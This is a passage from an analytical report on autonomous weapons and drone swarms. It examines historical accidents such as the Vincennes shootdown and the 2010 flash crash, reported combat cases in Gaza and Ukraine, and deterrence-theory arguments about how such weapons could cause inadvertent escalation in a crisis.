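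A sailor checking the new radar contact saw an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the sailor's device was still set to the airfield's range after the airliner had left. From then on, key members of the crew treated the airliner as an F-14. It did not answer their radio warnings, probably because its pilot was talking to air traffic controllers and not listening to the distress frequency. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. As the airliner came closer, crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes when he ordered the crew to fire two missiles.

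Several of the crew's reports and recollections contradicted the ship's own data:

| | What crew members reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Military code associated with F-14s | Code of a type civilian aircraft use |
| Altitude shortly before firing | About 7,800 feet and falling | Above 12,000 feet and climbing |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 380 knots |

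Nobody stopped the missile attack on the Iranian jet before it was complete. It killed all 290 people on board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

This was mostly human error, and automation bias does not explain it. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but relied on what colleagues were shouting. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. Greater trust in the computer might have saved the airliner. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft harmless, although this was easier for him because it was not flying straight towards his ship.

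The design of the equipment contributed to the accident as well as human error, although leaks from the inquiry led to headlines such as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. Operators had to adjust the identification device's range setting by hand to follow an aircraft, and the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude.

The officers who led and reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led it, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computers alone. General George Crist thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that correct data would have changed the decision, because an unidentified aircraft would still have been approaching during a battle. All three considered the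 captain's decision reasonable, but they were judging their own armed forces and lacked evidence that only Iran could supply, such as the flight recorder.

The first public explanation was also wrong. Crowe said that the plane had been diving outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty's investigation found that it had been climbing inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out. Nearly eight hours after the missiles hit, the regional US command was still describing the plane as a "probable F-14", though it had learned that an airliner was overdue in Dubai.

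In the hypothetical incident in the strait, Northland's defence minister could calm Southland by offering control logs within the hour. The Vincennes also had accurate records, but specialists needed time to extract and interpret them, and in the meantime officials repeated the crew's mistaken account. A government that first hears a false explanation from a rival may not believe the true one later.

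### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. According to Scharre's summary, US regulators concluded that a program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours to sell. High-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and to each other, and prices collapsed. Other researchers disputed this account, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. The analyses Scharre reviews agree at least that automated trading made the fall worse.

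No program had to malfunction for the market to fall. The seller's program followed its instructions, which took no account of price or time. People had set those instructions and were supervising the market, but they reacted too slowly to prevent the fall. Trading firms keep their programs secret from competitors, so nobody could have tested beforehand how the programs would behave together. Rival armed forces have even stronger reasons for secrecy, which is why Scharre warns of a "flash war" between automated forces.

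The fall ended after an exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in a major share-index contract for five seconds. Regulators later pursued further circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices drop too fast. Smaller crashes have continued, and on one day in August 2015 the breakers tripped more than 1,000 times. The breakers limit the damage from failures that nobody has managed to prevent, but they depend on an authority that all traders must obey. As Scharre points out, nobody can call a "time out" in a war. A government also cannot undo a mistaken attack, such as the sinking of a ship, the way an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade.

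### Why Scharre expects autonomous weapons to fail

Scharre's argument rests on the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory. Perrow argued that serious accidents may be rare but will eventually happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, even if everyone is competent. Complexity means that a system's parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure sets off the next before people can intervene.

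His best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal shut down the cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. Then a pressure valve stuck open, and its warning light failed. All this took 13 seconds. Operators needed eight minutes to find the first valve and more than two hours to find the second.

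Swarms appear to have both properties, because their craft constantly react to each other. An enemy will also try to make a swarm fail, a problem that nuclear engineers seldom face.

Scharre then asks how much damage a weapon could do before someone corrects it. Suppose that four weapons share a fault that makes them mistake civilian radars for military ones:

- A homing missile flies for less than five minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it has little chance to find the wrong one.
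- A Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two hours. It may find the wrong radar, but it destroys itself in its only attack.
- A reusable drone that needs approval for each attack might hit one wrong target, after which its operator can stop approving.
- The same drone without an operator could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

The fourth weapon is more dangerous than the others because nothing interrupts a repeated error, and every drone with the same software may be making that error at once. This is true even if it fails no more often than the other weapons, or less often than a person would. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Scharre compares a person who approves each attack to a circuit breaker, because that person can stop the weapon from repeating an error.

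Scharre cites the Patriot accidents as support. Human operators did not prevent either accident, since they approved the first shot and unwittingly triggered the second. But they could halt the batteries after each one, before more aircraft were lost. Without human operators, the fault that killed the Tornado's crew might have recurred many times among 41,000 sorties.

Whether a weapon is single-use or reusable also affects the risk of escalation. Launching a single-use Harpy already amounts to a decision to attack. A reusable armed drone may patrol during a crisis before anyone has decided to fight. If nobody has to approve its attacks, its software could in effect start the fighting.

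### Whether careful organisations can prevent accidents

Normal accident theory has a weakness as a guide to policy, because it does not predict how often failures will happen. Any event with a fixed chance above zero will happen eventually with enough exposure, but that could mean every year or every thousand years. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" argue that good management makes a large difference. These organisations, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carrier crews, operate dangerous systems with few accidents. They train people thoroughly, study near misses and assume that something is about to go wrong.

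The US Navy's submarines are the best evidence for this view. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 of them outside combat. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. In the following 40 years it lost one submarine, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Scharre accepts that the programme worked but doubts that many armed forces could apply the same standard to every autonomous weapon. Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones.

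The Patriot units show how hard it is to become a high-reliability organisation. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper about the problems that later contributed to the 2003 shootdowns, yet after the 1991 war the Army reduced its crews' training and experience. After the shootdowns, it improved the training and accepted that the system could be wrong. In 2017 Hawley still did not consider Patriot units high-reliability organisations, partly because soldiers moved on before they mastered the job. Similar errors continued to appear in tests of new software.

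Managers can also misjudge how safe their organisation is. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA's working engineers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at roughly one in 100, while managers estimated it at one in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later, so the engineers' estimate was much closer to the actual rate.

The high-reliability argument is therefore strongest for small, stable units that operate a few expensive machines. Swarms often won't fit that description, because armed forces want them to be cheap and numerous, and the Pentagon wants ordinary troops to control them. Still, the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* notes that the danger of rapid attacks on their own side encourages armed forces to keep people involved.

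### How far the cases apply to swarms

The Patriot and Vincennes crews fired partly because they believed a missile or aircraft was about to kill them. An uncrewed boat has nobody on board to protect, which removes one of the strongest pressures behind both accidents. Its owner can order it to hold fire even if that means losing it. But owners may not accept the loss of a whole swarm, and Scharre thinks limited self-defence may be justified for uncrewed craft that lose contact with their operators. A swarm with that permission could repeat the Patriot crew's mistake, and no operator would be in contact to question the decision to fire.

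Swarms are also harder to stop. The Patriot and Vincennes crews sat beside their equipment and could switch it off by hand, but a swarm's operator depends on a radio link that may be slow, jammed or broken. Each of those accidents involved a single aircraft, while a swarm can attack many targets before anyone understands the first mistake.

There is even less evidence about how governments react to such accidents. The Patriots killed allies, whose governments had good reason to accept that it was an accident, and Britain and the United States shared evidence during their investigations. Only the Vincennes case involved an adversary, Iran, which did not go to war with the United States over the airliner. That is reassuring, but it is only one case, and Iran had been fighting Iraq for nearly eight years. It may have held back more from exhaustion than because it believed the attack was a mistake.

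Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, write that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation. That record is encouraging but too short to rule out a substantial risk. If 20 comparable accidents had passed without a war, the chance of war from each could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Many less serious failures never enter the public record. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriots nearly fired on friendly aircraft in 1991, and Scharre writes that batteries repeatedly "shot down" friendly aircraft in training. The Defense Science Board's full report on the 2003 accidents is classified. If most harmless failures stay hidden, automated weapons do things their operators did not intend more often than the known cases suggest, but a smaller share of those failures causes harm. The higher failure rate raises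 the estimated risk of escalation, while the smaller share of harmful failures lowers it. Secrecy also keeps other armed forces from learning from near misses, though the Army had its own warnings about Patriot for more than a decade and did not act on them.

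## How swarms and autonomous drones have behaved in combat

Since 2021, armed forces have used drones that coordinate with each other and drones whose software chooses what to attack. None of the four best-known cases clearly combines the two. In Gaza and in Ukrainian attacks with Swarmer's software, the drones worked as a group, but people still played a large part in choosing targets. Near Bakhmut in 2024 and in Zaporizhzhia in 2026, software reportedly made the final choice, but there is no evidence that the drones coordinated.

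| Case | What people decided | What software decided | Evidence of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2021 | Which detected targets to strike | Parts of the search | Some, but disputed |
| Swarmer in Ukraine, reported 2025 | The target, or the area and the order to attack | Which drone attacks, and when | Good |
| Near Bakhmut, 2024 | The area | Whom and what to attack | None |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | The petrol station | Which object there to hit | None |

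News reports make swarms look more common than they are. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine, because writers apply it to large Russian attacks with Shaheds, long-range drones that explode on impact. However, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, has described reports that Russia is developing AI for actual drone swarms so that it needs fewer people and less training.

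### Israeli drones over Gaza, 2021

In May 2021 a company of Israeli paratroopers used groups of small drones to look for hidden targets in Gaza. According to the trade publication Defense Update, the company carried out more than 30 missions and destroyed dozens of targets several kilometres beyond the border. The drones located possible targets, and soldiers at the company's command post assessed them and chose which to strike. This took minutes, whereas requests for fire had previously taken hours to pass up the chain of command. Much of the time saved therefore came from letting a company commander approve attacks.

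Accounts differ on how closely the drones worked together and on what carried out the strikes. Defense Update describes drones that shared a network, operated as a group and took part in the strikes. The Times of Israel, as quoted by the website Legal Insurrection, reported that each drone monitored its own area and that other aircraft or ground units attacked when one detected a rocket launch. In that version, a computer could have divided up the land before take-off, and the drones would have had little to communicate. The Israeli drone expert Tal Inbar told reporters it was not clear that these were the world's first swarm attacks, according to UAS Vision.

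Defense Update mentions no mistaken strikes, but its account is admiring and does not discuss how often the drones directed soldiers to the wrong place. Because soldiers chose from what the drones had found, a mistaken strike would have been at least partly a human error. Gaza therefore provides early evidence that groups of drones can speed up an attack, but only weak evidence about whether they stay under control.

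### Swarmer's software in Ukraine

Ukraine provides better evidence of coordination. Most of the public detail comes from the Wall Street Journal's reporting in 2025, which other outlets summarised. According to one summary, *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a typical mission uses one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, each carrying up to 25 small bombs. The drones select which bomber attacks and when, based on its distance from the target, battery power and ammunition. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, reported that the drones can also change the plan in flight, for example if a battery runs low. This counts as a swarm in the strict sense, because information from one drone changes what the others do.

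SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* cites an officer who said one unit had used swarms more than 100 times. These swarms were small, although tests had involved up to 25 drones. Swarmer designed the software for up to 690 drones, but there is no combat evidence of how a swarm that large would behave.

Sources differ on whether the operator approves each target. In *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video and can abort the mission. But according to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, says the operator transmits a search area at the start and orders the drones to attack the target when they detect it. The first arrangement keeps a human in the loop, while the second could make the drones autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition, unless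 the operator already knows which position they will find. Both descriptions may be accurate for different missions.

Even with a person approving targets, two features of the software limit what that person can correct:

- The operator can transmit only once a minute, which gives the enemy less chance to interfere. An order to abort may therefore wait up to 60 seconds. At 10 metres per second, a drone covers 600 metres in that time. The delay that hurt performance in laboratory experiments was only ten seconds each way.
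- The drones keep attacking until they recognise that they have destroyed the target. If the software fails to recognise this, two fully loaded bombers could drop 50 bombs on a position where nobody is still fighting.

However, the software has no defensive functions and does not even make the drones dodge incoming fire, so it cannot repeat the Patriot crew's mistake of firing at a friendly aircraft in self-defence.

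The published summaries mention no attack on the wrong target. That is weak evidence of safety, because the information comes from the company and a satisfied customer. Suppose, generously, that all of the first 100 missions hit only what the operator wanted. The highest error rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

or about one mission in 33. An army might accept that rate against trenches full of enemy soldiers. It would be alarming for armed patrols near another country's ships in peacetime.

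### Ten drones near Bakhmut, 2024

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a front-line test two years earlier. The interview took place at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Soldiers or technicians sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Software on the drones chose whom to attack within the area people had selected. The drones reportedly killed at least two Russian soldiers.

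It is unknown whether the ten drones formed a swarm. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls them a small swarm but reports only that they cut their communications link and then searched with onboard AI. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, also uses the word without describing any communication between the drones. Kokhanovskyy said "there is no connection to the drone at all", as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. He was explaining that nobody could watch a video feed, so this does not rule out short-range links between the drones. Without evidence of such links, the test counts as ten autonomous weapons launched together.

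The reported result matched the operators' intent, but an order to destroy everything in an area is hard to violate. A drone could kill a medic, a prisoner or a soldier trying to surrender and still be following the order. Only an attack outside the area would clearly violate it, and without video, such an attack could have gone unnoticed. Somebody must have established the two deaths by other means, and what the other drones did is not public.

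The only source for the claim is Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial interest. Another article in Small Wars Journal reported that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules against fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack, and that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and has good reason not to, because confirmation would suggest that its forces had broken those rules. AVBrief reports that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test. The story is plausible, since the necessary technology existed in 2024, but a single unconfirmed test cannot show how reliably such drones choose targets.

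### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 2026

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is stronger because investigators had wreckage to examine. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian drone experts, commanders and forensic investigators concluded that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where its software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times).

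Three kinds of evidence support this conclusion. The drone had no antenna, so nobody was flying it by radio. It carried a camera, a small Nvidia computer and stored images of the terrain, which together would let it navigate by landmarks. Neither fact shows that it chose its own target, because a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot. The evidence that it chose its target is the code, which Ukrainian officials said listed the kinds of objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs of two other recovered drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) pointed out that the newspaper's report did not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

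About six drones were flying together and none was transmitting radio signals, so this was probably a mass attack without coordination. If they all carried the same recognition software, they could still all make the same error, such as misidentifying a water tank as a propane tank.

The drone probably chose the kind of object its operators intended but hit a wall instead, as a human pilot could also have done. It is also doubtful that the deaths were unintended. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming autonomous drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres, and anyone who attacks a working petrol station should expect to kill civilians. A weapon that reportedly selected its own target made a fatal error, but the incident does not show that software selected a target its operators would have rejected.

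Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators chose a category of target rather than a particular victim, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for the deaths. But they also chose the place, so the tanks at a named petrol station are arguably a specific target group selected by a person. That would make the drone semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". By this description, the drone had much less freedom than Kokhanovskyy says his drones had.

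Some experts told Kramer that armed forces should be required to put AI in their weapons, because a drone that can examine a target before striking is safer than an unguided shell. Critics answer that software may fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Self-targeting might reduce accidental deaths if it replaces unguided artillery, but increase them if it replaces a careful pilot who can see the target clearly. The Zaporizhzhia case cannot settle the question, because nobody outside Russia knows how many self-targeting drones flew or how many hit their intended targets.

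### Why jamming moves decisions on board

A remotely piloted drone normally needs one radio link to send video to its pilot and another to receive commands. Jammers disrupt these links by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. The interference is often worst near the target, where the enemy's jammer is close and the pilot is far away, so the pilot may lose control just before deciding whether to strike. Jamming can also block the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position.

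Armies have responded by moving one task after another from the pilot to the drone. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system that plans routes for a group of drones and lets them navigate without GPS. The system already delivers cargo at the front, with the operator taking over each drone for the last minutes of its mission. Other systems automate those last minutes too, by locking on to a target the pilot has chosen. A drone that also chooses its own target no longer needs a link to the pilot.

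A highly automated weapon can still leave the decision to attack to a person. In 2026 Ukrainian forces tested an interceptor against a Shahed in Kharkiv region, and Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reported that it automated 95% of the process from launch to destruction. The operator only had to click once. The percentage is a poor measure of human control, because that click may be the decision to attack.

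Autonomy could greatly increase the military value of drones. GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* gives one estimate that Ukrainian drones hit their targets 30–50% of the time and that AI might raise this to 80%. Hitting ten targets would then take about 13 drones instead of 20 to 33. The estimate is old and the 80% figure was a hope, but even a smaller improvement would matter to an army that uses huge numbers of drones.

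Russia also targets drone pilots. RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* reported that a Russian unit called Rubicon was searching for Ukrainian drone operators, and that Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, wanted operators to be able to work from any Ukrainian city. Moving pilots farther away protects them but leaves the drone dependent on a link that the enemy can still attack. Full autonomy removes both the danger to pilots and the dependence on a link.

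Jamming can disrupt a swarm's links between drones as well as its links with the operator. Designers can make those links short, rare or hard to detect, as Swarmer has done with its operator's transmissions. Or they can launch drones that each work alone in radio silence, like the ones in Zaporizhzhia. Heavy jamming may therefore lead militaries to field many autonomous drones before they field many autonomous swarms. Emergent behaviour would then be a smaller risk, but operators could not stop the drones after launch if they all made the same error.

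### US plans for a defence of Taiwan

American planners apply the same reasoning to a war with China over Taiwan. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that US forces need weapons that can complete a mission where communication is impossible. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator Initiative, which aimed to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous craft, meaning ones cheap enough to lose. They would operate closer to mainland China than commanders would want to send crewed ships and aircraft. Replicator also covered semi-autonomous weapons, so not all of the craft would choose their own targets.

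Around the end of 2024, the Belfer Center expected fully autonomous weapons suitable for Taiwan to be at least five years away. Simpler ones have appeared sooner. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs a few hundred dollars, but flying a short distance to a known petrol station is much easier than finding a warship across a wide stretch of ocean. In November 2026, Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* reported that analysts believed the United States had used autonomous weapons in its attacks on Iran that year. Small Wars Journal instead described AI in that war as a targeting aid, and said people keep the final decision under current US practice.

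The Belfer Center does not expect the United States to use its most autonomous weapons in every confrontation. It considers a blockade China's most likely move, with Beijing trying to stay below the threshold of open fighting. US leaders would then probably limit autonomous systems to tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying advanced smart mines, because of the risk of escalation and because nobody can fully explain the decisions of advanced AI models. But a mine that attacks ships without further human action is itself an autonomous weapon, and it would be in the water while both governments were still trying to avoid a war.

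This forecast is reassuring only if leaders can keep the weapons' autonomous functions switched off until a war begins. The drones would have to be near Taiwan before an invasion or arrive quickly to be useful, and the Belfer Center urges planners to decide where to put them before a conflict. A blockade could also turn into open fighting within hours. Commanders who expected jamming to cut their links to the drones when that happened would have a reason to authorise autonomous attacks early.

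Training data is another weakness. The Pentagon has little real data on how Chinese forces would look and move in a large war, so developers would have to rely partly on artificial data. If a simulation omits something common in the strait, such as fishing boats sailing close to naval vessels, every weapon trained on it may misread the same scene.

### Limits of wartime evidence about escalation

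Combat in Ukraine provides almost no evidence about how a government at peace would interpret and respond to a stray attack. Russian airstrikes had already killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians, so the Ukrainian government did not have to decide whether the Zaporizhzhia strike was an act of war. Drone incursions into countries at peace provide better evidence of how governments make that decision.

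It also does not show that autonomous weapons made the war more intense. Ukraine has tested self-targeting systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Fedorov, and Russia has tested its own in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Jamming and the loss of pilots gave both armies a reason to develop such weapons regardless of what the other side did, so these tests do not necessarily mean that each side was responding to the other's escalation.

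Failures are also more likely than successes to stay hidden. A Ukrainian unit whose drones attacked its own troops would not want to publicise the attack, especially if the drones broke official rules, and companies trying to sell their software have a reason to keep its failures quiet. Each side does have an incentive to expose the other's failures, which is how the Zaporizhzhia strike became known. But that also took luck, because some of the Russian drones had failed to explode and the computer in the one that killed the civilians was unencrypted. If Russia encrypts the next version, investigators may find a camera and a computer but be unable to tell what the drone was programmed to look for.

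The same lack of records would make an accident harder to explain in a crisis. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons operating without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. If Northland's boats had worked that way, its defence minister could have offered Southland only an assurance until somebody recovered and examined a boat. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators had the wreckage in their own city, but the New York Times report on what had guided the drone came seven weeks after the strike.

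## How autonomous weapons change a crisis, according to deterrence theory

Most writing on how a government at peace would respond to a stray swarm is theoretical, because the war in Ukraine offers little evidence on the question. Deterrence theorists work out what each side in a crisis would choose, given what it wants, what it fears and what it expects the other to do. They can explain how a war might start between two governments that both want to avoid one, but not how likely such a war is, because their conclusions depend on assumptions about weapons that few rivals have yet had available in a crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds logical arguments on both sides of the related debate about AI and nuclear stability, and too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim.

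Writers who expect autonomous weapons to make crises more dangerous have four main reasons. The weapons may react too quickly for people to intervene, adversaries may misread them, governments may take more risks when no crew is in danger, and leaders may use them to make threats that nobody can withdraw.

### Speed and the flash war

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe a severe political crisis in which two rivals fear imminent war and have stationed swarms close to each other. At that distance, a side that waited for a person to assess an apparent attack could lose its swarm before firing a shot. Both sides therefore let software respond within a split second, by dodging or possibly by firing back. If one swarm's software mistakes the sun's glint for a rocket's flame, it may fire at a swarm that was doing nothing. The other swarm's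 software then correctly detects an attack and returns fire, so one program's error starts a fight that neither government chose.

This can happen only if the swarms are close together, each side expects heavy losses from waiting, and both let software fire without an order. The designers must also have failed to find the problem in advance, which is likely, because rivals do not share their software for joint tests. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, doubts that experience will help much. Each side will keep replacing its software to stay ahead, so lessons from one encounter may not apply to the next. A perfectly predictable program would also be easy for an opponent to exploit.

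Altmann and Sauer use civilian examples to show that programs can drive each other to extremes. Besides the flash crash, they cite two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs kept reacting to each other in 2011 until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. One of the sellers eventually intervened, before anyone had bought the book. They also cite false alarms of nuclear attack, during the Cold War and since, some caused by sunlight reflected off clouds or by training tapes loaded by accident. People had between ten minutes and several hours to check those alarms, depending on the weapon, and discovered the error each time, but two swarms at close range would leave no time to check.

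One way to stop the exchange is to require a swarm to absorb the first strike. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), imagines a swarm patrolling a disputed border when a missile battery's radar locks on to it. The swarm's software calculates that a missile would destroy 5–10% of the craft. Under the rule Leys proposes, the craft may dodge but may not shoot until a missile has exploded. If the alarm was false, no missile explodes and the fighting never starts. Crewed ships and aircraft can't reasonably follow this rule, but a swarm can lose several craft and keep operating.

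The rule works less well in the situation that worries Altmann and Sauer, because a rival swarm at close range might destroy most of the craft at once. It also makes an exception for attacks that threaten human life, so a swarm escorting a crewed ship could still fire first because of a false alarm about a missile heading for the ship. Otherwise, the rule protects a government that adopts it from starting a fight because of its own swarm's false alarms, even if its rival refuses to adopt it.

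About 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, including guns that shoot down missiles when too many arrive for a ship's crew to handle. Altmann and Sauer distinguish these defences from the weapons they fear, because the guns stay on a ship or a trailer and fire at incoming objects within tight limits. Two ships that only shoot down missiles cannot set each other off until somebody launches a missile, a safeguard that is missing between two swarms that can attack each other. Altmann and Sauer accept that the scenario would not apply to a war against an opponent without autonomous weapons.

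Even if two swarms did destroy each other in a minute, the battle would become a war only if a government sent more forces or had already allowed other units to join in automatically. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), the defence researcher Burgess Laird explains that when fighting moves faster than political decision-making, leaders have little time to exchange messages or look for a diplomatic way out, and a government that fears a rapid defeat may escalate to avoid it.

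Requiring a person to approve each attack would not entirely remove this pressure. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three US officers, wrote a fictional account of a flash war between the United States and China in which neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. Leaders authorised the worst strikes themselves, and afterwards nobody was sure what had caused the war. The story illustrates a weakness in the safeguard, though it is not evidence that such a war would happen. A leader with three minutes to decide, using information that several automated systems have already processed, may approve an attack without having much control over events.

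### Misreading a swarm

Verbruggen argues that an adversary will understand a swarm even less well than its operator does. This applies to unarmed swarms too. In Verbruggen's example, a swarm with no combat role accidentally enters foreign airspace, and the other state may mistake the intrusion for an attack. The operator may be unable to correct that impression quickly, because there are few ways to change a swarm's behaviour after launch.

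If armed and unarmed swarms look alike from a distance, officers who see twelve boats off Southland's coast have to rely on what they already believe. In a quiet month they might assume the boats are surveying the seabed, but in a crisis they might prepare for an attack by the same boats.

Misreading can also happen during a conflict, when governments use military moves to send messages. Laird's RAND commentary describes a commander who reduces attacks to signal restraint or open space for negotiations. A person on the other side might recognise the offer, but a weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity may respond to the lull by attacking harder. It could also misclassify a show of resolve as preparation for a strike. This assumes that the weapon has no rule for responding to a pause and that no commander controls how hard it attacks. Governments can avoid both conditions if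 they plan for them in time. Laird acknowledges that human commanders also misread such signals.

An adversary may identify an attack correctly and still misjudge its purpose. Laird imagines a war in the Baltic states around 2030, in which NATO is trying to expel a Russian invasion force. NATO swarms attack air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO regards this as an ordinary part of the campaign, but Moscow may see it as the start of an attempt to disable the defences and communications on which its nuclear forces also rely. If Russia then escalates, the escalation is inadvertent, even though the swarms did what their operators wanted. According to Laird, Moscow already views American precision weapons this way, so much of this danger would exist without swarms, but autonomous weapons would add to Moscow's fear.

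Uncertainty about what a machine was doing can also help governments avoid a war. Leys imagines a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shooting down a Turkish jet with several prominent politicians on board. Russia says that the targeting software may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. Turkey asks the United States, its NATO ally, to take military action. If the shooting was an accident, Leys argues, there is no one to blame or retaliate against. The United States does not want to fight Russia, so it can accept that possibility and propose inspecting the battery instead.

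This excuse works only if the injured side has a reason to accept it. Leys notes that leaders may hold the weapon's owner responsible anyway and retaliate to protect their credibility. If nobody can check the explanation, a government that attacked on purpose could also give it, so a rival is unlikely to believe it twice in a short period. In another of Leys's scenarios, an American drone and a Chinese air-defence system destroy each other, along with the logs recording why the first shot was fired. Each government accuses the other, and the fighting spreads. Leys therefore proposes that autonomous weapons save the data behind a decision to fire in self-defence before firing. Reliable data would make a true claim of accident easier to believe, but it would also remove the doubt that let Washington stay out of the Turkish dispute.

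### Taking more risks when no crew is exposed

A government that sends a crewed ship into disputed waters has to consider how its public would react if the crew died. An uncrewed boat removes that worry. Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms could make leaders more willing to attack first because the craft have no crew, are cheap enough to lose, and are hard to stop when they attack as a group from many directions. They think this risk comes from the combination, and that no single feature would transform military decisions. They also accept that states don't necessarily use a weapon more often because it is cheap.

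In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues expect a similar effect in smaller confrontations. Rivals of similar strength may enter more low-intensity conflicts if both can fight without losing soldiers, and any of these conflicts could widen. China's delegation made a broader version of this argument at United Nations talks in 2018, saying that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold of war.

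Removing the crew from a weapon takes away much of the restraint on leaders who mainly fear casualties among their own forces, but it makes little difference to leaders who fear retaliation, a trade embargo or losing the war. Leaders may still be blamed for accidents. Leys cites a study that found people hold civilian and military leaders just as responsible when an autonomous weapon malfunctions and kills someone.

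Leys also gives a reason why such incidents might be easier to settle. In one scenario, a Chinese drone flies dangerously close to an American fighter and its four autonomous escorts in a disputed zone in the South China Sea, and one of the escorts rams it. Both governments complain and send more patrols, but no pilot has died, so neither faces a public demand for revenge. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises over patrols "more likely but less dangerous".

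Replacing crewed patrols with uncrewed ones could raise or lower the total risk of a wider conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that crewed patrols cause two incidents a year, each with a 1% chance of starting a wider conflict. The expected number of wider conflicts is then 0.02 a year. If uncrewed patrols cause six incidents a year, each with a 0.25% chance, the expected number falls to 0.015. If they cause twelve, it rises to 0.03. The result depends on how many more patrols governments send out and how much less dangerous each incident becomes, and nobody knows either amount.

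Leys's reassurance applies best when only machines are lost. In the hypothetical strait, Northland's boats are uncrewed, so it can take more risks without endangering its own sailors. Southland's cutter has a crew, and the deaths of three crew members have angered the Southland public. Northland's leaders may underestimate how strongly Southland will react because they have lost very little themselves.

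### Threats that nobody can call off

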